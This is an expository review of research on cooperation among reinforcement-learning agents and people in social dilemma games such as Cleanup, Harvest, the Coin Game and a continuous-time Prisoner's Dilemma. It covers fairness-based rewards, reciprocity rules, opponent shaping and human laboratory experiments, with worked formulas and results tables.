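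Suppose a low-reward agent has a running total of 0.5 in a range from 0 to 1, and each high-reward agent has 1.5 in a range from 0 to 3. The low-reward agent is 1 behind five of its nine companions, so with Demir and colleagues' α of 3, it loses 3 × 5/9, or 1.67, at every step, which is more than it gets from three apples. After the correction, everyone's total is 0.5, so the penalty is zero.

Demir and colleagues made two further changes. They multiplied the penalties by 4 for low-reward agents and by 6 for high-reward agents, on the principle that those with more influence should bear more responsibility. They also replaced global knowledge of rewards with information that agents exchanged when they could see each other. With all three changes, both types of agent cooperated more and fought less than under ordinary inequity aversion. Because the main comparison combined the changes, it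 does not show how much each contributed.

The correction can also miss an agent's disadvantage, because the range includes only what that agent has already experienced. An agent that others have always kept from the apples has a low maximum and may appear to be doing well. This could matter when agents differ in position. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes a four-agent Harvest in which two agents start near the apples and two start farther away. Ordinary inequity aversion performed poorly there, while training on the group's total reward favoured the two that started closer. Demir and colleagues did not test their correction on unequal starting positions.

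### Caring about the total as well as the gap

A group can be perfectly equal because everyone has nothing. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore combined a concern for equality with a concern for others' returns. With two agents and positive returns, each one's utility is

$$u = \left(a R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-a)R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

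The weight a measures selfishness. When ρ is 1, the utility is a simple weighted average, and lower values of ρ favour more equal returns.

For Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. An agent's utility is then 10 if both agents earn 10, but only 3.4 if it earns nothing and the other earns 20. With ρ = 1, the unequal outcome would have a utility of 14, so an altruistic agent would prefer to clean indefinitely while its partner ate.

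Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents ten times with each method in a difficult version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

| Method | Runs in which both cleaned | Runs in which one cleaned | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism with fairness | 9 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 7 | 0.14 |
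| Selfish learning | 0 | 10 | 0.12 |

With the normal beam, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined preference and in three with inequity aversion. In two-agent Harvest, the combined preference yielded a reward of 0.72 per step, compared with 0.43 for inequity aversion, but this comparison used only one random seed. The method uses expected future returns, whereas inequity aversion uses past rewards, so the gains may not come from altruism alone. Pairs are also an easier test than groups of five because each agent receives a larger share of the benefit from its own work.

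In all ten runs with the selfish pairs, one agent cleaned. A two-move model of the game as Chicken would predict this, because both agents get nothing if neither cleans, but each would prefer that the other do it.

### Who cleans first, and who keeps cleaning

Larger groups face two problems. The first is the start-up problem: when few others contribute at the start, an agent may hold back because its effort could be wasted. Once enough others contribute, the agent can benefit without helping, which is the free-rider problem. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) separated the two in a game about planting.

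In this game, 24 agents share a map with berries of five colours. Berries ripen faster when more of them have the same colour, so everyone benefits if one colour takes over. Agents can replant unripe berries in another colour, but this takes time they could spend eating. In the standard version, an agent gets a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

When all 24 agents had the same favourite colour, they agreed on what to plant but did not turn all the berries that colour. Once it made up about 58 per cent of the berries, agents did better by harvesting and leaving the planting to others. When Köster and colleagues divided the agents into four equal groups with different favourites, the groups made little progress towards any colour, fought more and ate less. If one agent planted a berry red, another might soon replant it blue.

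A large enough group could overcome the start-up problem, although size did not guarantee success. In one long run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, the map gradually turned to the largest group's colour. Members of two smaller groups learned to plant it, although they preferred other colours. The ability to punish did not always help, since the agents settled on a colour more fully when Köster and colleagues disabled the beam that removed rivals.

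Köster and colleagues note that with two groups and two colours, the strategic problem reduces to a familiar two-move game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. This game captures the disagreement over colours but not when agents stop planting, which depends on how long planting takes and how fast berries ripen.

The start-up problem is probably mild in the original Cleanup, because the river's pollution starts only just past the limit and any waste an agent removes helps. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) made the problem harder by adding a second type of pollution. Apples grow faster when one type is much scarcer than the other, and none grow if agents clean both equally, so two cleaners can cancel each other's efforts.

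Vinitsky and colleagues let their agents learn from every punishment in the group. Each agent predicted which behaviour the others would punish, then received a bonus for punishing that behaviour and a penalty for punishing anything else. Across ten runs, these groups concentrated more on one type of pollution and collected more reward than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. However, the method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment appears early in training. In a version of the berry game, some groups settled on a colour that none of their members preferred.

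Getting agents to start the work also doesn't settle who will keep doing it. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* reports that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. One remedy was a ledger that recorded every agent's estimated returns across episodes and gave less weight to the gains of an agent that had been ahead. In Escape Room, where some agents must take a penalty for pulling a lever so that others can leave, agents with the ledger took turns pulling it. The running totals in Cleanup could not support this turn-taking because they reset to zero every episode.

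## Reciprocity when no single move counts as cooperation

Hughes and colleagues got agents to cooperate by changing their rewards. Reciprocity gives even a selfish partner a reason to cooperate without changing the rewards. Tit-for-tat does this by copying the partner's last move, but this doesn't work on a grid, where answering a step left with another step left neither rewards nor punishes the partner. A reciprocal agent first has to work out whether the partner's behaviour was helpful, and then respond with a series of moves.

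### The Coin Game

Much of the research on this problem uses the Coin Game. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced it under the name Coins. A red and a blue player move around a five-by-five grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

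Suppose that both colours are equally common and that two players who want the same coin are equally likely to reach it first. A player's average payoff per coin is then:

| | Other player takes only its own colour | Other player takes every coin |
|---|---|---|
| Take only own colour | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Take every coin | 0.75 | 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich's trained policies produced payoffs in the same order, averaging 68 per game for R, −56 for S, 109 for T and 2 for P. A two-move model therefore describes the incentives well, but it does not help an agent recognise a defector, because a blue player walking towards a red coin may be about to take it or may be heading for a blue coin beyond it.

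Ordinary learners do not discover reciprocity on their own even in a much simpler setting. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained selfish agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted 20 rounds on average. The agents could see both players' last moves, so they could have learned tit-for-tat. But the agents cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice in a single round, and the game was then no longer a dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built a reciprocal agent from separate parts.

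### Comparing the partner with a cooperator

They called their rule approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. It has four steps:

1. Train one pair of agents on their own rewards and another pair on the sum of both agents' rewards. In the Coin Game, the first pair learned to take every coin and the second to take only their own colour.
2. Whenever the partner's move differs from the one the cooperative policy would have made, simulate the game many times from each of the two moves, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average return is its debit.
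3. Add up the debits, and follow the cooperative policy as long as the total stays below a threshold.
4. When the total passes the threshold, follow the selfish policy for k steps, then clear the total and cooperate again.

In symbols, the debit for a move a in state s is

$$D = Q(s, a) - Q(s, a_C)$$

where a_C is the cooperative policy's move and Q is the partner's expected return if both players cooperate from then on. The agent chooses k so that the punishment costs the partner more than α times the debit, with α above 1.

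Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blue partner steps left where the cooperative policy would have stepped up, but both routes reach the same blue coin equally fast. The debit is zero, so the red agent ignores the difference. If blue steps onto a red coin instead, it gains 1 but is slightly further from its next blue coin, so the debit might be 0.9. That exceeds a threshold of 0.5, so red punishes blue, and with α = 2 the punishment has to lower blue's payoff by more than 1.8. If each step of mutual selfishness lowers blue's payoff by 0.05 compared with cooperation, red must be selfish for 37 steps.

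Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with a version of grim trigger that treated any deviation from the cooperative policy as defection. The table shows each strategy's average total reward in the Coin Game.

| Strategy | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 68 |
| Always defect | 109 | 2 | 2 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 2 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

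The grim agent behaved like a defector even with a cooperative partner, because cooperators trained separately take different routes to their coins and it treated the first such difference as a defection. amTFT avoided this problem by judging moves by their effect on the partner's return. Its partner also earned 65 by cooperating and only 32 by defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained new selfish agents against fixed partners. Those paired with amTFT learned to take only coins of their own colour, while those paired with a pure cooperator or a pure defector learned to take every coin.

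However, to follow this rule, the agent has to see the partner's moves, know the partner's rewards and have an accurate simulator of the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich also assume that any cooperative policy works well with any other. If there are several incompatible ways to cooperate, two willing partners might still fail to cooperate.

### Judging the partner by one's own rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer dropped some of these requirements in their second rule, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC). In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), agents using CCC watch their own rewards instead of the partner's moves.

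In the game Fishery, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so each agent cooperates by leaving the young fish for its partner. An agent cannot see what its partner does, but it can count the mature fish that arrive.

The agent again has a cooperative and a selfish policy. It cooperates as long as its total reward so far is above a threshold:

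$$\text{threshold}_t = (1-\alpha)\,C_t + \alpha\,E_t$$

Here C_t is a deliberately low estimate of what the agent would have earned by step t with a cooperative partner, and E_t is what it would have earned on average with a defector. Both come from simulated games. In Fishery, C_t was the 10th percentile of earnings in the cooperative games, and α was 0.05. If C_t is 90 and E_t is 40, the threshold is 87.5, so an agent that has earned only 80 becomes selfish.

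CCC agents in Fishery cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards do not depend on the starting state. If the partner is cooperative, both players eventually average the same reward as under mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner eventually averages no more than it would under mutual defection. The partner can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer describe as "giving flowers to apologize".

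One drawback is that the agent responds more slowly to defection after a long period of cooperation. Suppose cooperation brings an agent 1 per step, being exploited brings it 0, and the threshold rises by 0.95 per step. After 500 cooperative steps, the agent's total reward is 25 above the threshold, so its partner can defect for about 26 steps before the agent reacts. After 5,000 steps, the partner can defect for about 263. Classical tit-for-tat retaliates in the next round no matter how long the players have cooperated.

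### Luck, intentions and mistakes

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared their two rules in a version of the video game Pong. A player who scored got 1 point and the other lost 2, so the best joint result came from hitting the ball gently back and forth. In a risky version, the other player lost 20 with a probability of 0.1, which kept the average loss at 2.

| | CCC, ordinary | amTFT, ordinary | CCC, risky | amTFT, risky |
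|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward when playing against itself | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Reward against a defector, relative to mutual defection | −4.6 | −5.2 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did at least as well as amTFT, which is more complex and needs simulations. In the risky version, a partner did better by defecting against a CCC agent. After the partner has scored five times, there is still a 59 per cent chance that the agent has lost nothing, in which case it cannot detect the defection from its rewards. An amTFT agent reacts to the partner's expected gain from a shot, which is the same in both versions. These games lasted 1,000 steps, and CCC should do better in longer ones, where the effects of luck average out.

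However, amTFT agents paired with each other did worse than CCC agents paired with each other in both versions, especially the risky one. The rare large losses make simulated returns noisier, so amTFT needs more simulations to estimate a debit accurately. The amTFT agents probably scored low because they sometimes mistook harmless shots for defection and punished each other.

Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the difference between intentions and outcomes with an experiment on people. One person chooses which of two dice will decide how a sum of money is split. One die usually gives an equal split and the other usually gives an unequal one. Someone who looks only at outcomes will blame a person who chose the fair die but was unlucky. People's reactions depend heavily on the outcome of the throw, even when they know which die was chosen. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that artificial agents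 will need to combine evidence about intentions and outcomes.

Mistakes lower payoffs even when cooperation and defection are single moves. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally misread each other's last move, one misreading starts a chain of alternating retaliation, and another can end the chain or turn it into mutual defection. In the long run, all four combinations of moves become equally common, however rare the mistakes are. If mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0, the average payoff falls from 3 to 2. A threshold like the one in amTFT prevents small errors from starting such a chain, but it also lets a partner gain a little by defecting without being punished. As evidence about a partner's behavior gets noisier, a reciprocal agent must either tolerate more cheating or punish innocent partners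 more often.

### Learning to match a partner's helpfulness

Both of these rules switch between two ready-made policies. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) objected that cooperation comes in degrees and that two policies may not be enough in larger groups. In Cleanup, for example, the group does best when some agents clean while others eat, so there is no single cooperative policy for everyone to follow.

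Eccles and colleagues trained selfish agents, which they called innovators, alongside imitators. An imitator estimates the "niceness" of each of the innovator's moves, meaning how much the move changes the imitator's own expected return:

$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

V(s) is the imitator's expected return when the innovator is in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return once the innovator has made move a. The imitator adds up recent niceness values, with older ones counting less, to get a total N for the innovator. It applies the same estimates to its own moves to get its own total, and receives an extra reward of

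$$-\left(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}}\right)^2$$

The imitator therefore loses reward if it is either less or more helpful than the innovator. Unlike amTFT, this method can produce any degree of cooperation. It uses the partner's observations and moves but not the partner's rewards, and it works only if both agents have the same abilities and payoffs.

In the Coin Game, the network learned a sensible measure of niceness. It scored taking the imitator's coins at −0.35 on average and everything else at almost zero. The pairs earned more than selfish agents but did not come as close to full cooperation as amTFT had. Eccles and colleagues suggest that amTFT gives a learning partner a clearer signal because it switches abruptly between two policies.

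The method's advantage is that it also works in Cleanup and Harvest. Eccles and colleagues put one innovator with four imitators in each game. In Cleanup, the innovator regularly went to the river and several imitators followed, which increased cleaning and the group's reward. In Harvest, the group at first depleted the apples earlier and earlier, then recovered as the imitators learned to recognise sustainable picking. The groups learned faster when the researchers replaced the niceness network with a hand-written measure, such as the number of other apples near the one an agent picked.

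Further tests support the view that reciprocity caused the change. When copies of a trained Cleanup innovator continued to learn without imitators, they soon stopped cleaning. Copying the innovator's typical moves without matching its niceness did not help at all. The evidence that the innovator influenced individual moves is weaker. Eccles and colleagues measured statistically how much one agent affects another's behaviour. The innovator's influence was 0.97 on imitators using the hand-written measure of niceness but only 0.35 on those using the learned one, compared with 0.27 between ordinary selfish agents. Four of the five agents had a built-in reward for reciprocating, so the experiments show how one selfish agent behaves among reciprocators, not how reciprocity might spread through a selfish group.

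### Anticipating how the partner will learn

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) wanted reciprocity to arise from learning instead of from a rule or an added reward. Their method, LOLA, keeps agents selfish but lets each one account for how its policy will affect the other's next learning step. This approach became known as opponent shaping, although the other agent may be a partner.

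Suppose that a single number x describes the agent's policy and y describes its partner's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. An ordinary learner changes x in proportion to the effect of x on V₁. A LOLA learner adds a second term:

$$\Delta x = \delta\left[\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial x} + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}\right]$$

The agent's learning rate is δ, and it assumes the partner's is η. The last factor measures how a change in x alters the partner's incentive to change y, and the factor before it measures how much a change in y is worth to the agent.

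For example, let x be how reliably the agent rewards cooperation and y how often the partner cooperates. Raising x by one unit lowers the agent's immediate payoff by 1, so an ordinary learner lowers x. Suppose raising x by one unit also increases the partner's incentive to cooperate by 0.5, and each unit of y adds 3 to the agent's payoff. With η = 1, the second term is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the total is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. A LOLA learner therefore raises x and becomes more reciprocal out of self-interest.

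Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation brought −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. Impatience does not explain the ordinary learners' failure to cooperate, because the discount factor was 0.96, well above the 0.5 needed for tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation with these payoffs. The researchers classed 81 per cent of the LOLA agents' play as tit-for-tat, but they also classed 21 per cent of the ordinary learners' play that way even though those agents almost always defected, so the rewards are clearer evidence than the labels.

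In the Coin Game, ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. These LOLA agents had direct access to each other's policy parameters. When they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour, that share fell to about 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from an agent that ignores colour. Much of the benefit therefore depended on information that agents would not normally have.

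Later researchers found a problem with LOLA's assumption that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the result "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) showed that this kind of behaviour can make LOLA fail, and restored a term that Foerster and colleagues had left out of the update. *LOQA* (2024) traces this line of corrections. In 2026, Duque and colleagues used opponent shaping to study climate investment.

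### Shaping can also mean exploitation

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called Shaper to influence a partner over many episodes. The partner is an ordinary learner that updates its policy after each episode. Shaper keeps its memory between episodes, so it can infer how the partner is changing without seeing its parameters. The researchers update Shaper's policy only after the whole series, to increase its total reward.

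| Game | Shaper | Its partner | Two ordinary learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, per round | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.0 each |
| Coin Game, per episode | 4.63 | −3.35 | 0.47 and 0.26 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, per episode | 22.44 | 21.49 | 5.56 each |

In the first two games, Shaper exploited its partner. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which had the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments, the partner did worse than it would have under mutual defection. Anticipating a partner's learning therefore leads to cooperation only under some conditions. LOLA agents cooperated when each tried to shape the other, but Shaper's partner did not try to shape Shaper.

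The last game had a better result for both players. In it, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix each one holds determines how it plays when they meet. In the first 20 episodes, Shaper picked up almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones. The partner was left mainly with "cooperate" coins, earned some reward with them, and learned to collect more. Shaper achieved this result partly by restricting what the partner could do. Someone who looked only at the final rewards might have mistaken its strategy for tit-for-tat.

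### Is the Coin Game a good test?

Khan and colleagues also questioned whether high scores in the Coin Game require reciprocity. An earlier shaping method earned 5.44 there, more than Shaper's 4.63, even though it had no memory and so could not keep a record of the partner's behaviour. They found that an agent can often infer what has just happened from the current positions. For example, if both agents and a coin are on the same square, the agents have almost certainly just gone for the same coin, and a new one has appeared underneath them. At least one of them must therefore have been taking the other's colour.

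The memoryless agent's success seems to contradict Lerer and Peysakhovich, who wrote that agents without memory cannot maintain cooperation in the Coin Game because the current state contains no information about the past. But the two groups used different versions of the game. In Khan and colleagues' version, a new coin appears one step after an agent takes the old one. In the original, when the grid is empty, a new coin appears with a probability of 0.1 per step, so its position reveals less about the past. The memoryless agent also succeeded by exploiting a learner, whose average was −4.17, rather than by maintaining cooperation. The finding shows that the Coin Game is a poor test of memory, but it does not show that agents can reciprocate without memory.

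Skill can also distort the results. Khan and colleagues found that a trained agent could take all the coins before a new partner reached any, which kept the partner from learning. The partner's low reward might then be mistaken for an effect of shaping. They recommend first checking that a new agent can learn alongside a trained one.

The game may also be closer to a two-move model than it looks. In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) used a three-by-three version that restarts after every coin. They recorded the moments before each reward in random play, sorted them into two clusters and trained one network on each. One network went for coins of the agent's own colour and the other for coins of the partner's. Agents then chose which network to follow at every step, which made the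 game a repeated choice between cooperating and defecting again. This works largely because a coin's colour shows whether taking it is cooperative or selfish. Apples in Harvest have no such marking, and picking one that would be harmless to take from a full patch may ruin a thin one.

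## People playing cooperation games in space and real time

Selfish learning agents seldom discover reciprocity unless researchers build it into their rules, rewards or learning method. People often reciprocate without such help, but how much they cooperate depends heavily on how fast they can respond to each other. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) changed only the timing of an ordinary two-move Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation rose from almost none to nearly 90 per cent.

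### Two moves, three kinds of timing

Students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played 32 one-minute periods per session in anonymous pairs, with a new random partner each period. A full minute of mutual cooperation paid 10 points (R), and a full minute of cooperating with a defector paid nothing (S). The temptation payoff T was 14 or 18 and the punishment payoff P was 4 or 8, so greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) could each be 4 or 8. Each point was worth 5 cents.

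In the continuous version, players could switch moves at any time, saw their partner's current move, and earned points at the rate for the current pair of moves. In the eight-step version, players learned their partner's choice only at the end of each 7.5-second step. In the one-shot version, they learned it when the minute was over, and only their final choices counted.

The table gives the median share of the minute in which both players cooperated, leaving out the first 12 periods.

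| Greed | Fear | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 8 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

The payoffs had little effect in the continuous version but a large one in the eight-step version, where cooperation disappeared whenever fear was high. Fear may not be the only cause, because a higher P also reduces what a pair gains by cooperating, from 6 points to 2.

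The computer chose the opening moves at random, so three-quarters of the continuous pairs started with at least one defector. Of these, 95 per cent reached mutual cooperation, typically in under three seconds. They usually kept cooperating until the last few seconds, when one player defected and the other quickly followed. When a player defected before the last ten seconds, the defector was the first to switch back in 82 per cent of cases, and the partner was first in another 16 per cent.

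A few players switched to defection and back before their partner could respond, which earned them a fraction of a cent. Friedman and Oprea attributed this mainly to mistakes or boredom. With only two buttons, players developed policies that included tests, apologies and a planned defection at the end.

### How a fast response removes the gain from defecting

Suppose T is 14, P is 4 and both players are cooperating. A player who defects earns 14 points a minute instead of 10 until the partner responds. The median response took 0.62 seconds, about 1 per cent of the minute, so the gain is about 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 points, or a fifth of a cent. Once the partner also defects, both earn 4 points a minute instead of 10, so 0.4 seconds of mutual defection cancels the gain. If the partner needs a full 7.5-second step to respond, the gain is 0.5 points, and cancelling it takes 5 seconds of mutual defection.

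This explains why early defection does not pay, but players also know when the minute will end, and each would like to defect just before the other does. A player who expects the partner to defect at second 58 should defect slightly earlier. The partner should anticipate that and defect earlier still, and so on back to the start. Standard theory for games of fixed length therefore predicts defection throughout.

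Friedman and Oprea adapted an argument by the economist Roy Radner to explain why players don't follow this reasoning all the way. They compared the cost of defecting too late with the cost of defecting too early. Let τ be the response time as a share of the minute. A player who waits too long earns nothing instead of P until they respond, and misses the extra T − 10 they could have had by defecting first. The loss is

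$$(T + P - 10)\,\tau$$

however long they meant to wait. A player who defects too early, when the partner would have cooperated for a further share z of the minute, loses

$$(10 - P)(z - \tau)$$

compared with the best possible timing. The next table works out both losses in points, taking half a minute as the example of defecting too early.

| Greed | Fear | Continuous: too late | Continuous: too early | Eight steps: too late | Eight steps: too early |
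|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.08 | 2.94 | 1.0 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.12 | 2.94 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 0.75 |

In the continuous version, a player who waits too long to defect loses so little that they can safely cooperate almost to the end without knowing their partner's plans. In the eight-step version, the median pair cooperated only in the two cases where a player lost less by defecting too late than by defecting too early.

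With further assumptions about when players defect, the same argument gives a prediction for the median share of time in mutual cooperation:

$$1 - \sqrt{2}\,\frac{T\tau}{10 - P}$$

This predicts cooperation rates between 87 and 97 per cent for the continuous version, close to the observed rates. For the eight-step version, it predicts 59 and 47 per cent when fear is low, compared with observed rates of 75 and 50 per cent, and zero when fear is high. But Friedman and Oprea chose these assumptions after seeing the first results, and they acknowledge that other assumptions would give other equilibria. They therefore ran new sessions with between 2 and 60 steps a minute. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the steps became shorter, as they had predicted, and came close to the continuous level with one-second steps.

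Earlier theorists predicted constant defection, constant cooperation or almost any mixture, depending on how they modelled continuous time. In a 1993 simulation by Huberman and Glance, cooperation died out in a spatial version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when players moved at different times.

Cooperation between two players can also harm others. Friedman and Oprea open their paper with the example of a computer system that let airlines quickly see and match one another's fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the airlines used it to keep prices high, costing consumers up to 2 billion dollars.

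A one-shot payoff table would have missed the effect of timing, but the effect could be shown by adding real time without a spatial grid. The result also depends on each player seeing exactly what the other is doing. In the Coin Game, a player's steps often leave its aim unclear, so its partner could not confidently respond within 0.6 seconds. Fast moves alone are also not enough, since ordinary learners in Cleanup and Harvest failed to cooperate even though they could change course at every step.

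### People at the river

Marco Janssen, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues published laboratory experiments in 2008 and 2010 in which people shared resources that changed across space and in real time. Few experimenters have used such tasks. One reason, according to McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, is that traditional modelling tools cannot analyse them. McKee and colleagues also tested whether people divide a commons by territory, a possibility for which they cite the 2008 paper. They used Cleanup, a game in which apples stop growing unless someone leaves the orchard to clean the river.

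The 120 participants, with an average age of 21.5, came from the participant pool of University College London's psychology department. After six tutorials, they formed 24 groups of five. Each group played 14 episodes of about two minutes each, seven in each of two conditions. Half the groups started with one condition and half with the other. Participants earned half a penny per point on top of a fixed £15.

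In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked alike, and each player saw only their own bar. In both conditions, players could give up 4 points to take 40 points from someone else.

McKee and colleagues also trained learning agents in corresponding conditions. The table shows averages per episode for groups of five.

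| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Total points | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when others could identify them. All the differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were much smaller for people. Anonymous human groups did 85 per cent as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80 per cent as many points, while anonymous agents earned 56 per cent as many points as identifiable agents.

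The incentives may help to explain why people went on cleaning when they were anonymous. McKee and colleagues sorted participants into cooperators, who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode, and defectors, who cleaned less. They then compared how many apples each type ate:

| | No one else cooperates | All four others cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 150 | 372 |
| Defector | 110 | 466 |

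A defector did better than a cooperator when everyone else cooperated, but a lone cooperator did better than a member of a group in which everyone defected. This is the pattern of Chicken, with greed and no fear, so even a selfish player would have some reason to clean if no one else did. The comparison is imperfect, however, because participants chose how much to clean, and a nimble player could pass the threshold quickly and still have time to eat.

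### Did people take turns?

McKee and colleagues conclude that groups with identifiable members took turns cleaning the river rather than dividing it into territories. The evidence for turn-taking is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

The turn-taking score depends on the order in which players enter the river, and specifically on how many entries others make between a player's own. It is 0 if one player makes every entry and 1 if all five rotate strictly. Five players entering in random order, each equally likely to go next, would average about 0.59. People scored 0.62 when identifiable and 0.58 when anonymous, so their average is hard to tell apart from that random order. Some groups may still have rotated deliberately, with their high scores offset by low scores from groups in which one or two players made most of the entries. The identifiable agents scored 0.75, a much clearer sign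 of rotation.

The territoriality score has a different problem. McKee and colleagues describe it as running from 0, when all members use the same area, to 1, when no areas overlap, but their formula gives 1 divided by the average number of group members who set foot on each visited square of the river. The human scores correspond to roughly 2.8 members per square in the identifiable condition and 2.4 in the anonymous one. If people spend more time in the river, more of them will step on the same squares and the score will fall. The lower score in the identifiable condition may therefore be a by-product of extra cleaning.

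Groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more. In a statistical analysis, turn-taking accounted for 71 of the 245 extra points that people earned in the identifiable condition and 124 of the 265 that agents earned. But McKee and colleagues did not assign groups to take turns or not, so turn-taking may not have caused the higher earnings. Attentive players might both share the cleaning and harvest well.

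### How the agents were built to match

The agents were independent learners with memory. They started from the ordinary reward for apples and received a penalty that depended on how their recent cleaning compared with the group's:

$$\text{learning reward} = r - \alpha\max(\bar{c} - c,\,0) - \beta\max(c - \bar{c},\,0)$$

Here r is the ordinary reward, c is the agent's recent cleaning and c̄ is the group average. At every step, c shrinks by 3 per cent and rises by 1 if the agent cleans. The weights varied between agents, averaging about 2.7 for α and 0.18 for β, so an agent was typically penalised much more for cleaning less than the group average than for cleaning more. With these average weights and a group average of 5, an agent at 2 loses 2.7 × 3 = 8.1 per step, more than it gains from eight apples, while an agent at 8 loses only 0.54.

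The formula resembles the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents in 2018, but it compares cleaning instead of rewards, so the modeller has decided in advance what cooperation consists of, as in a two-move model. The formula doesn't directly require agents to clean, though, because it imposes no penalty if nobody cleans.

The penalty may also explain why the agents took turns. When an agent stops cleaning, its recorded contribution falls by half after 23 steps and to about 5 per cent after 100. If the others are still cleaning, it soon has to go back. A record that fades this fast would favour short, frequent visits by everyone over long shifts by one or two agents. McKee and colleagues could check this by training agents whose records fade more slowly.

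To simulate anonymity, the researchers gave agents information only about the contributions of others within nine squares. They trained 120 agents per condition for 100 million steps each, equivalent to 100,000 episodes. The human participants played for less than half an hour, not counting the tutorials. The model may therefore describe how people behave once they know the game, but it does little to explain how they learn it.

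People and agents also played by different rules, because people react more slowly. For people, apples grew at the full rate until waste covered 30 per cent of the river, and stopped growing when it covered 60 per cent. For agents, growth began to slow with the first piece of waste and stopped at 32 per cent. Human episodes also had twice as many steps, so only the direction of the differences between conditions can be compared between people and agents, not the number of points or the amount of cleaning.

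### The 2025 paper

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same results from the same 120 participants. It adds a new analysis and interpretation but does not independently confirm the results.

To check for learning, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues compared the groups' earnings in the first and last episodes of each condition and found no significant change. This makes it less likely that people were still learning the controls, but each comparison had only 12 groups and could have missed a modest improvement.

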